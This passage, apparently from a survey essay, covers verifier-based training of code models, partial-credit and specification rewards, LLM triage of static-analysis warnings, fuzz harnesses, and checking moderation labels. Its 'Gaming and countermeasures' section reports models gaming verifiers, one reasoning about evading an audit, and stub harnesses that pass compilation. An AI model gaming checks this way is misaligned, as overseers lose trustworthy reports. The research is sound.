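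However, some of the specifications did not capture the exercise, so part of this gain was worthless. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks from a larger collection and kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful specifications that were neither trivial nor too revealing. In a new run on these tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell back to 0.097. The new tasks were also harder, so the difference between 0.581 in the first run and 0.247 in this one doesn't measure how much of the first gain was worthless. Tan concludes that filtering made the reward more faithful but also rarer, which leaves more groups with no successes.

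For the third run, Tan switched to a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed up to four attempts in a row, with Dafny's error messages in between. Success on the first attempt earned 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 32.5%, and was 31.1% at the end. (The thesis's abstract reports a rise "from 9.7% to 31.1%", but the 9.7% is the final reward of the smaller model in the previous run.)

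Part of this gain came from learning the required answer format, since the share of malformed answers fell from about 70% to 1–2%. The model learned little about repairing failed attempts. Of 90 successes that Tan logged on held-out tasks, 87 came on the first attempt.

For the search experiments, Tan left GPT-5.3 Codex unchanged and varied the procedure around it. The most elaborate version splits a Lean theorem into smaller statements, has the model prove each one, splits the difficult ones again, and puts the pieces back together for Lean to check. Tan tested it on 26 tasks that a baseline had failed to solve:

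| Procedure | Tasks solved (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Direct attempt with up to five repairs | 12 |
| The same, with access to Lean tools | 6 |
| One level of splitting, no repair | 7 |
| One level of splitting, with repair | 14 |
| Repeated splitting, repair and tools | 17 |
| Repeated splitting and a model that reviews failed proofs | 18 |

Since the model was the same in every version, Tan attributes the differences to the procedure. Tools alone seem to have given the model more ways to waste effort. The best version cost $133, while direct attempts cost $19. Its advantage did not carry over to a large existing project, a cryptography library, where repeated splitting solved two of 30 tasks and direct attempts solved three.

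The training and search results aren't directly comparable because the models, languages and tasks all differ. Tan also never ran a trained model inside the search procedure, so it is unclear how much improvement the two methods would give together.

### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, report the strongest training results so far. Their model, a version of Qwen3.6 with 35 billion parameters, can work on a program for up to 20 turns, running the verifier and reading its messages. The specification is fixed, and the reward depends on how many proof obligations the model has met:

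score = sum of (weight × share proved) / sum of weights,

where both sums run over the kinds of obligation in the task. Suppose a program has two postconditions with weight 1 and four checks against run-time errors with weight 0.5. An attempt that proves one postcondition and all four checks scores (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67, while one that proves only the checks scores 0.33. A complete proof earns a bonus of 2. The software counts the obligations before the model starts, so adding easy ones doesn't raise the score.

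With these scores, a group of eight failures can still update the model, because some failures score higher than others. The model was tested on 124 held-out programs from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. Training raised the share for which it wrote verified code from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward of 1 or 0 and otherwise identical settings, the share reached 71.0%. Training the model to imitate the benchmark's own solutions lowered the share to 53.2%. The 93.5% result includes help from a second model trained to write proof annotations. Without that help, the share was 88.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 97.6% without this training.

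Ma and colleagues attribute the advantage over the 1-or-0 reward to the groups in which every attempt fails, but this is probably only part of the explanation. When the model received working code and had to write only the annotations, it started from a similar rate, 67.4%, yet reached almost the same rate with either reward, 76.7% and 75.2%.

Partial credit probably mattered more on SWE-Proof, whose tasks are based on real changes to Python projects. Before training, the model could annotate only 3.1% of the held-out programs, and training raised this to 68.8%. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer never got above 3.4%, so partial credit does not help much when a task is far beyond a model. Each of these figures is the best of several measurements made on the same small set of held-out tasks during training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

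### When the model writes the specification

In the work of Tan and of Ma and colleagues, the reward depends on checking code and proofs against a specification that the model cannot change. If the model instead wrote the specification for finished code, a vacuous specification would earn the full reward.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second part to the reward, which is the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. It gets these wrong outputs by altering the program's own outputs, as VeriContest does. In its example, a method returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for `[3,1,4,1,5]`, and 99 for the empty array.

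One specification requires a non-empty array and a result at least as large as every element, so it rejects only the 3 and scores 0.25. A second allows empty arrays and also requires the result to be an element of the array unless the array is empty, so it rejects all but the 99 and scores 0.75. Unlike Post2Exe, this test also penalises an overly narrow precondition, because a specification that excludes an input counts as accepting every output for it.

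On programs unlike those used in training, the answers of a model with 7 billion parameters passed verification about 50% more often than after imitation alone, and its specifications rejected about 26% more of the wrong outputs. Both figures are relative increases, not percentage points. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same task, also distinguishes specifications that merely verify from those that are stronger than the reference.

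This reward trains the model to write specifications that match what the code does, including any bugs. Such a specification helps someone verify code that calls the method, but it doesn't show that the method does what its author intended.

### Gaming and countermeasures

In several of these projects, models learned to get their output accepted by the verifier without proving the intended claim. Training can spread this behaviour quickly. When Aggarwal and colleagues turned off AlphaVerus's filters in a test on 100 programs, one such output was used as an example in later prompts, and the model soon produced the same kind of output for every program.

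AlphaVerus normally has three filters. A script searches for forbidden constructs, a model compares each translation with the original, and another model tries to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program. If the trivial program passes, the system discards the translation.

Ma and colleagues check every submission with an audit that can overrule the verifier. The audit compares the specification with the original and looks for steps the model left unproved. A submission that fails the audit scores less than an honest partial proof, and one that fails because of an unproved step scores less than submitting nothing. At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, the failure rate fell to almost zero. On SWE-Proof, 0.4% of the largest model's submissions still failed when it wrote both code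 and proof.

These rates include only what the audit detects, and its list of constructs that leave a step unproved may be incomplete. After one penalty, the model wrote about whether a different wording would get past the check. Ma and colleagues penalise only the submitted program, because earlier research found that penalising such reasoning teaches models to hide it.

### Learning a grader's mistakes

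Developers can't use a verifier for most writing and conversation, so they commonly train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) takes a similar approach to prose, with a reward learned from expert writing. It notes that models optimised without a verifier tend to produce fluent but poor text.

A learned grader accepts some wrong answers, and training a model on its verdicts makes those answers more common in the model's output. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the grader accepts 5% of the time, and a wrong answer that it rejects 85% of the time. If developers keep only the accepted answers and the model learns to imitate them perfectly, the new model gives the right answer 67% of the time and a wrong one 33% of the time. The grader accepts all of these answers,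 so another round of training would change nothing. A sound verifier would have rejected the original 5%, leaving only right answers to imitate.

Errors in the human choices have the same effect if the reward model learns them. Developers can collect new labels for the wrong answers that the reward model scores highly, but first someone has to notice that those answers are wrong.

### Transfer to tasks without a checker

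A verifier's reward depends only on what the verifier examines. If it accepts both a clear program and an unreadable one, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not train the model to prefer the clear one. Training on this reward improves the properties the verifier checks, and any other improvement is a side effect that has to be measured separately.

Some of the skill carries over to other verifiers. Ma and colleagues trained their model on Dafny and not on Verus, but the share of Verus tasks for which it wrote verified code rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. For annotations alone, the share rose only from 9.5% to 13.1%, or three more tasks out of 84.

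They also had the model fix real software bugs while proving a formal model of the required behaviour. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, but the training also rewarded fixes that passed the projects' tests. In a version without the annotation specialist, the proofs improved but the fixes showed no clear trend. These results are weak evidence that learning to write proofs makes a model better at fixing bugs.

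Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training transfers to conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the reward between copies. For mathematics problems, their checker compares the model's final answer with the known answer, so it doesn't examine a proof.

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
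|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics prompts, answer checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training with the checker improved conversation, but far less than training with the reward model did. More checked data is unlikely to close the gap, since a model trained elsewhere on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers scored 30.3%. On ordinary mathematics, the reward model almost matched the checker, although it was never given a correct answer. On harder competition problems, the checker did slightly better, with 14.3% against 11.7%.

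The starting model had not been trained as an assistant, so part of the rise from 4.3% may come from learning to answer a request at all. A language model graded the conversations, and it may share preferences with the reward model. The gap remained on a second conversation benchmark after a correction for length and formatting.

Developers can also make more of a task checkable. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) does this for logic problems in English by supplying the premises in formal notation too. A program can then check each intermediate conclusion during training, but only for problems that come with a formal version.

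## Bug reports that can be replayed and false-alarm labels that cannot

A static analyser searches code for possible bugs without running it and prints a warning for each suspicious place. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, studied 433 such warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where developers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each one. 328 of them (76%) were false alarms, so companies would like language models to sort the real bugs from the false alarms.

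The function below is simplified from code in an Android audio driver, with the names changed. A user's program supplies the 64-bit numbers in `value`.

```
int items[16];

int set_types(struct control *c)
{
  if (c->value[0] > 16) return -1;
  int n = c->value[0];
  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = c->value[i];
  return 0;
}
```

The analyser warns that the write to `items[i]` may go past the end of the array. A model might answer "false alarm", because the function returns early if the number is above 16. Or it might answer "real bug" and offer the input −4,294,967,279, which passes the check because it is negative. But `n` holds only the lowest 32 bits of the input, which equal 17, so the loop writes to `items[16]`, one past the last element. Anyone can confirm this by running the function on that input with sanitizers on.

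The bug is real, and the vendor has patched it. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier language-model filter and a manual review had both missed it.

"False alarm" means that no input triggers the error. As with a solver's answer of "unsatisfiable", there is no example to show, and the model usually supplies only the label and an explanation.

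A wrong "false alarm" label can also do much more harm than a wrong "real bug" label. A wrong "real bug" label might waste an hour of a developer's time, or a few minutes if it comes with an input to run. A wrong "false alarm" label removes the warning from the list, so the vulnerability stays in the code until someone else finds it, possibly an attacker.

### Letting the analyser decide

Li and colleagues built a system, EVIDENT, in which the model never decides whether a warning is false. It works like this:

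1. The model reads the driver's code and writes a harness, a small C program that sets up what the suspicious function needs and then calls it.
2. The harness gives each numeric input every value that its C type allows.
3. Software checks the harness for mistakes that could hide a bug, and the model can correct any it finds.
4. Eva, a plug-in for Frama-C, analyses the harness. For each variable, it calculates a set that includes every value the variable could have at that point. The set may be too large, but it leaves out no possible value.
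5. EVIDENT removes the warning only if the harness passes the checks and Eva rules out the error. In all other cases the warning stays on the list.

The third step is necessary because Eva analyses the harness, not the whole driver. A model might generate a harness that restricts `value[0]` to a presumed normal range of 0 to 16. Eva would then correctly find no error in the harness, although the driver still has one. Lim and colleagues similarly objected that theorems about fuzz tests cover only what the test does.

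EVIDENT checks for three kinds of mistake, all of which models made in practice. In one harness, the model gave an index its full range but then added a bounds check that removed the dangerous values before calling the driver. In another, it built an object with the wrong layout. Eva stopped at an invalid access to that object and never reached the suspicious line, so it reported no error there. In a third, the model left a function pointer empty, so the driver took a fallback path that skipped part of the code named in the warning.

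Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them confirmed bugs and 160 false alarms. They compared it with BugLens, an earlier filter, and the coding agent Codex, both of which leave the final classification of each warning to the model.

| System and model | False alarms removed (of 160) | Real bugs removed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVIDENT, GPT-5.5 | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
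| BugLens, GPT-5.5 | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |
| EVIDENT, GPT-5.4 mini | 78 | 0 | 59.0% |
| BugLens, GPT-5.4 mini | 28 | 4 | 32.0% |

With GPT-5.5, EVIDENT left 36% of the false alarms on the list and lost no bugs, while BugLens left 21% and lost 35% of the bugs. BugLens has the higher accuracy because accuracy counts both mistakes equally. BugLens left 59 warnings for people to read, and EVIDENT left 98. At 15 minutes per warning, reading 39 fewer saves just under ten hours, or about 42 minutes for each of the 14 bugs BugLens lost, and few companies would accept missing bugs in a phone's kernel to save that much time.

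Other tests gave the model more control. When GPT-5.5 chose the input values itself and no checks ran, the system removed 116 false alarms but also nine reports of real bugs, eight of them because the chosen range was too narrow. With full ranges but no checks, it removed one real bug report. When GPT-5.5 saw Eva's results and made the final decision, it removed four fewer false alarms than Eva alone and also removed four real bug reports. In three of those four cases, it had made a mistake about how C handles integers.

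The zero in the table is encouraging, but a system that loses 7% of bugs would still have about a 5% chance of losing none of the 40. All but one of the 40 came from the same analyser. Li and colleagues also developed the checks using harnesses for the same 200 warnings, although a different model had written those harnesses. The checks cover only known kinds of honest mistake, and a model that learned to get warnings removed, like the models that learned to game a verifier during training, might find errors that the checks miss. For a removed warning, EVIDENT therefore offers a sound analysis of the harness and partial evidence that the harness represents the driver.

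EVIDENT's other mistakes mostly waste time. For example, a harness that calls the driver function directly skips any checks that the function's callers make. Eva then analyzes inputs that the function could never receive, which may keep a false alarm on the list but cannot hide a bug.

### Other measurements from 2026

Du and colleagues report much higher removal rates at Tencent. Their best method, which combines a model with static analysis of the path to the suspicious line, removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs. The methods they tried cost between $0.0011 and $0.12 per warning. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested coding agents on the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of small test programs. The best agent reduced the false-positive rate from over 92% to 6.3%, but Xiong and Zhang warn that aggressive filtering can also remove real vulnerabilities.

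The Tencent result depends on labels from two rounds of human review. Du and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the reviewers discarded real bugs, but people did discard the Android bug. If the reviewers and the model both dismiss a real bug for the same plausible reason, the study counts it as a correct removal. Human labels are therefore least reliable for the more serious mistake, dismissing a real bug. The same could be true of some of Li and colleagues' 160 false alarms, though for the ones EVIDENT removed there is also Eva's analysis.

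A wrong "safe" label can also mislead the next model that reads it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to audit vulnerable and patched versions of C and C++ functions, and added notes that appeared to come from a static analyser. Notes falsely stating that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. Notes falsely stating that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it.

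Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. One model's accuracy rose by 12 points when each note was checked against the code in a separate request and the model was then shown which notes were wrong. A second model gained half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant. Because the check also relied on a model's judgment, it could reduce the problem but not rule it out.

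Some systems avoid removing warnings just because the model gave no usable answer. *QASecClaw* (2026), a filter for security warnings, keeps the whole batch if the request to the model fails or the answer is unreadable. A readable but wrong answer can still remove a real warning.

### Thirty-seven crashes outside the vehicle software

A crash can also mislead if it happens in a program other than the one in question. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) used static analysis to select 740 places in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. Two small open-weight models then wrote 2,960 fuzz harnesses to test whether an attacker could exploit those places.

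Only 701 harnesses compiled at first. Most of the others failed because they referred to parts of Autoware incorrectly. The models then had up to three rounds to correct them using the compiler's error messages. The stronger model eventually got all of its harnesses to compile, but often by replacing the missing parts of Autoware with stubs, short stand-ins it wrote itself, which the compiler does not distinguish from the real code.

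Of the 652 harnesses that ran, 615 ran for the full time without a crash and 37 crashed, all in stubs. One harness was supposed to test the component that smooths the vehicle's speed, but it crashed on a faulty list access in the model's own version of a helper function, and no Autoware function was involved.

The 615 quiet runs are also weak evidence about Autoware, because most of those harnesses ran stubs instead of the intended code. Each run also lasted only 60 seconds instead of the planned 600. Haque and colleagues confirmed no weakness, which they attribute to the failed harnesses rather than to safe software. Larger models would probably connect more harnesses to the real code, but someone would still have to check that they had.

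Harnesses for ordinary libraries have similar problems. *HarnessAgent*, a system described in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), found 15 real bugs but produced 43 false crashes. Some harnesses called internal functions before the library was ready, and others freed memory that the library was still using.

In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent test its own harnesses before using them, by writing inputs designed to expose mistakes. Across new and existing harnesses, the checks stopped 58 crashes caused by the harnesses themselves. The researchers then sent 42 bug reports to software projects. Developers confirmed or fixed 29 of the bugs and rejected two reports.

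People write faulty harnesses too. Sheng and colleagues found 53 faults in 586 harnesses already in use for Google's OSS-Fuzz, and project maintainers confirmed 45. Correcting the faults exposed two library bugs that the harnesses had hidden. One, in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL, was more than 25 years old.

### When a crash is evidence

A crash supports the answer "real bug" if it meets three conditions:

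- **The real target code runs.** Haque and colleagues require a harness to compile against the target package, link to the real implementation and reach the suspicious branch. A script can compare the source with the original and look for the target's functions in the record of calls that led to the crash.
- **An attacker could supply the input.** Sheng and colleagues require that a harness can reproduce the crash through the library's public functions, since calls to internal functions may bypass its defences. For the audio driver, the replay should start from an ordinary program that makes a system call.
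- **The run is reproducible.** Another person with the same build and input should get the same crash. Bugs that depend on timing may need many runs, and a single failure to reproduce one doesn't show that it is absent.

A script can do much of this, but someone has to decide which inputs an attacker controls. A crash caused by a configuration file may not matter if only an administrator can edit that file. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how 75 project committees wrote down such decisions before a large AI scan. Each committee stated what its software trusts, what the people who run the software are responsible for, and what is out of scope.

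### Asking for evidence instead of a label

The audio driver had another warning, about code that looks much the same:

```
length = *values++;
if (length > 18) goto end;
for (i = 0; i < length; i++)
  id[i] = *values++;
```

The warning about the array `id` is a false alarm. The array has 18 elements, and `length` is an unsigned 32-bit number. The program reduces the user's number to 32 bits before checking it, whereas the earlier function checked it before reducing it. GPT-5.4 mini in BugLens kept the warning because it never compared the check's limit with the array's size. The same model in EVIDENT wrote a harness, and Eva ruled out the error.

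A proof that this error is impossible can be very short. A write past the end would require 18 ≤ i, the loop requires i + 1 ≤ length, and the check requires length ≤ 18. Adding the three inequalities gives

18 + i + 1 + length ≤ i + length + 18, which simplifies to 1 ≤ 0.

This is the same kind of certificate that a solver can produce for `sum_to`. It shows that the path to the error is infeasible, meaning no run can follow it. For the earlier function, a solver would instead find values that satisfy all the conditions, including the input −4,294,967,279. A solver can therefore provide evidence whether or not the path is feasible.

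As in proof-carrying code, a tool has to derive the conditions from the code. If the model wrote them and left out the step where the first function reduces the number to 32 bits, the certificate would be valid for the wrong program.

Other labels can be replaced in the same way:

| Label | Evidence to ask for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Real bug | an input that triggers the error | run the program |
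| False alarm | a proof that no run reaches the error | proof checker or sound analyser |
| The two programs are not equivalent | an input on which their results differ | run both |
| The two programs are equivalent | a proof covering every input | verifier or proof assistant |
| This input no longer triggers the bug | the patched program | run it on the old input |

DafnyCert uses a differing input in this way to show that a contract is weak. The claim in the last row is deliberately narrow, because "the bug is fixed" would again be a claim about all inputs. A patch that rejects only −4,294,967,279 would pass the replay but still accept many other dangerous numbers.

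If a model can produce neither kind of evidence, the answer is "undecided", like a verifier's "inconclusive", and the warning stays on the list for a person to read.

### Severity ratings

When a bug report meets all three conditions, the maintainers still have to decide how serious the bug is. A crashing input is not enough to determine severity, which also depends on how people use the software, what an attacker would gain, and what other defences are in place.

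Models seem to be much better at finding bugs than at rating their severity. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports a review of 1,752 findings rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% to be high or critical, so they lowered the rating of nearly a third of the real ones.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* compares the model's ratings of 27 published vulnerabilities with those of independent scorers and maintainers. Mythos rated eight as critical, and only one of those ratings held. One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, and Mythos described an attacker using it to take control of other users' workflows. Anthropic's public list now rates a flaw of this kind in Temporal as low.

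Evidence can replace some parts of a severity rating. For example, a working attack on a test server would confirm a report that someone without an account can take over the server. But a rating of "critical" is also a judgment about how urgently people should act, which running the program cannot establish.

### More than 5,000 reports and 629 patches

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, uses Claude models to find vulnerabilities in important software. For open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count on a dashboard. These were the figures on 2 November:

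| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms reproduce each issue and assess its severity before writing a report. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic calls this human work the bottleneck. Replay could probably shorten the work, because a machine can rerun a crash and check that the real code caused it. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability, so some candidates may have nothing to replay.

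Even a confirmed bug may not need a patch. Anthropic counts a real bug as a valid finding even if it is already known or maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside their threat model. The firms confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them maintainers would want to hear about.

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without review by the firms. Some maintainers had asked for this, but it means they have to sort the reports themselves. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the results for 34 of them. Stenberg's project rejected 19 because they weren't vulnerabilities,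 confirmed six as low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. One project is a small sample, but 19 rejections are hard to reconcile with a rate of 94.2% unless the outside firms filter out many reports or use a looser definition of a vulnerability.

VulnCheck also counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and called the result a failure. The dashboard's figure of 629 is probably a better count of patches, since it includes fixes that maintainers released without publishing an advisory. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found it only partly justified. Most of the reported bugs are still unpatched by either count. The 629 patches cover 12% of the reports, though many reports are recent and patches take time.

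A crashing input shows a maintainer that a bug exists and provides a first test for the patch. The maintainer still has to recognise duplicates, find the cause, design a change that doesn't break other programs, and release it. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches, according to an article reposted on longform.social.

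## Classifications that no verifier can check

Maintainers who doubt a bug report can try to reproduce the crash, but a moderator who doubts a model's label has no equivalent test. If a platform has a model label 10,000 forum messages as harmful or harmless, rerunning the model on a message shows only whether it gives the same label again, not whether the label is correct. No other tool can check the label either, because "harmful" has no formal definition and the label comes with no evidence for a program to examine.

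A verifier can sometimes prove that small changes to a message would not change its label. People can also read a random sample of the messages and estimate how many of the 10,000 labels are wrong. Neither result shows whether any particular label is right.

### Three obstacles to checking a label

Some claims have no agreed definition to check against. Two careful moderators can know everything about a message and its sender and still disagree about whether it is harmful. The platform could define a message as harmful if it contains the words "you're dead", and a program could check that. But this would be a different claim from the original, because a joke between friends may contain those words and many real threats don't.

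Other claims have a clear definition, but the facts that decide them lie outside the computer. The diagnosis "This patient has a broken wrist" means that a particular bone is cracked, and no analysis of the patient's typed description can establish that. An X-ray can, if someone trusts the machine and the person who reads the image. The claim "The sender of this message is under 13" has the same problem.

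A completely formal claim that concerns only the machine can also take too long to check. One example is the claim that adding ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to a certain threat never changes its label to "harmless". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible additions, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 3 × 10^30 years. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any sound verifier that only runs the model, without looking inside it, may have to try every input in the worst case. Verification becomes practical only when the set of inputs has a structure that lets a tool analyze it as a whole.

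### Proving that a label is stable

Verifiers for neural networks look inside the model. They treat the classifier as a function f, and the property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x.

For an image, ε usually limits how much the brightness of each pixel may change.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains the main methods. The simplest replaces every number in the network with a range and calculates the ranges layer by layer. In the paper's example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so the method gives z a range of −4 to 4. If the label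 changes when z exceeds 3, the verifier can't rule out a change of label.

But z is 2x₁, so it stays between −2 and 2, and the label never changes. A method called CROWN can prove this because it expresses the bounds in terms of the original inputs. Both methods are sound, but the simpler one leaves more true claims unproven.

CROWN's bounds can also be too loose. A complete verifier then splits the problem into cases. Many networks consist largely of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0, so the verifier can handle a unit's two possibilities separately. Each split can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

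A robustness proof shows that a label is stable, but the label can still be wrong. If the model wrongly labels a joke as harmful, the proof only shows that it gives every nearby message the same label. A model that labels everything harmless is robust at any distance. Too much robustness is also a fault, because "I will hurt you" and "I will not hurt you" differ by one word and need different labels.

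### How far neural-network verifiers reach

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the tasks that current verifiers attempt. The one closest to the forum messages is safeNLP. Its classifiers recognise, for example, requests that could lead a medical chatbot to give harmful advice. Its developers prepared each task in three steps:

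1. A language model and some editing rules reword a sentence in ways that are supposed to preserve its meaning.
2. Another model turns each version of the sentence into a list of 30 numbers.
3. A program finds the lowest and highest value of each number. These ranges form a box that contains every version.

The verifier then has 20 seconds to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The classifier is tiny, with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

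Such a proof covers infinitely many points in the box, but those points are not messages. The box may leave out rewordings that nobody generated and include sentences with a different meaning. The proof also doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers. The claim that the rewordings preserve the meaning is another unverified judgment, made partly by a language model.

One competition task also tests verifiers on a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be checked range from a change to a single pixel to small changes across the whole image. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's image transformers have only two or three layers, and they label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify graphics-card memory as a practical limit, since a single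 very wide layer can take up 4 GB before the verifier has calculated anything. Verifiers are far from being able to produce this kind of proof for a large language model that labels forum messages.

For one set of image classifiers, Ladner and colleagues report both the accuracy and the share of labels that the winning verifier could prove stable. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each image:

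| Images and permitted change | Correct label | Correct and proved stable | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 of full brightness | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| The same, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The developers had trained these networks specifically to make such proofs possible. Allowing larger changes lowers accuracy a lot, as the two CIFAR-10 settings show. "Correct" means the label matches a reference label for the image, so even here the proof covers only the label's stability.

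Neural-network verifiers can have bugs too. The competition for these tools gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One of its benchmarks encodes 100 SAT formulas with known answers as neural networks, to catch tools that "prove" something false. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its numbers, which can change the result for an input very close to the boundary between two labels.

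### Reading 400 of the 10,000 messages

Nobody can prove the labels right, but the platform can estimate how many are wrong. Moderators draw 400 messages at random, label each without seeing the model's label, and compare. Suppose they find 12 of the model's labels wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2% (using the Wilson formula), or roughly 170 to 520 wrong labels among all 10,000 messages. At 15 seconds per message, reading the sample takes 100 minutes, compared with 42 hours for the full set.

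The estimate does not identify the wrong labels among the 9,600 messages that nobody read. Reading more messages narrows the interval but cannot prove that the unread ones are labeled correctly. Even if moderators found no errors in 3,000 random messages, the error rate could be as high as about 0.1%.

Even with a 3% error rate, the model could miss most of the harmful messages. Suppose moderators considered 16 of the 400 messages harmful, and the model missed nine of them and raised three false alarms. It would have missed 56% of the harmful messages, yet a model that labelled everything harmless would have had an error rate of only 4%. Because the sample contains only 16 harmful messages, the miss rate is also very uncertain, with an interval of roughly 33% to 77%. Moderators need more harmful messages to measure it better, but the missed ones are scattered among thousands of messages labelled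 harmless.

Errors may also cluster in one group of users. If 500 of the messages are in a language the model handles badly, and 30% of their labels are wrong, those messages account for 150 of the roughly 300 errors. The sample would contain only about 20 messages in that language, and moderators would see the pattern only if they looked at each language separately.

The estimate also applies only to the messages from which moderators drew the sample. Next month's messages may contain new slang, or spellings people chose because they get past the model. By contrast, a proof about a program remains valid as long as the program and the conditions in the proof stay the same.

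### Agreement between moderators

In the sample, a label counts as wrong when the moderator disagrees with it, but moderators make mistakes too. If they mislabel 2% of messages, a perfect model would appear to make about eight errors in 400. The platform can look for these mistakes by having two people label the same messages.

Suppose each moderator marks 16 of the 400 messages as harmful, and they agree on eight of these. They also agree that 376 messages are harmless, so they agree on 96% of the sample. This sounds good, but of the 24 messages that at least one of them marked as harmful, they agree on only a third. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Fan and colleagues used for their contract ratings, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

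κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each moderator gave out the same number of each label at random. Here pₑ is 0.04² + 0.96², or 0.923, so κ is 0.48.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when AI agents should ask before acting, contains a more extreme case. Two reviewers judged whether 200 actions by agents were correct. One marked 197 as correct and three as uncertain, and the other marked 192 as correct and eight as incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have produced 94.6% agreement, so κ was only 0.17. The reviewers had different ideas of what "correct" meant when an agent substituted a safer action for the expected one. *DelegationBench* therefore does not use correctness as a validated measure. The same reviewers also judged whether the actions were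 safe, and agreed on 98.5% of them, with a κ of 0.79.

A low kappa may mean that people don't share a definition of the label. A high kappa shows that they apply the label in the same way, but they may all be applying it incorrectly. For example, two moderators with the same training may both miss a threat written in slang that neither knows.

### Correcting the model's count

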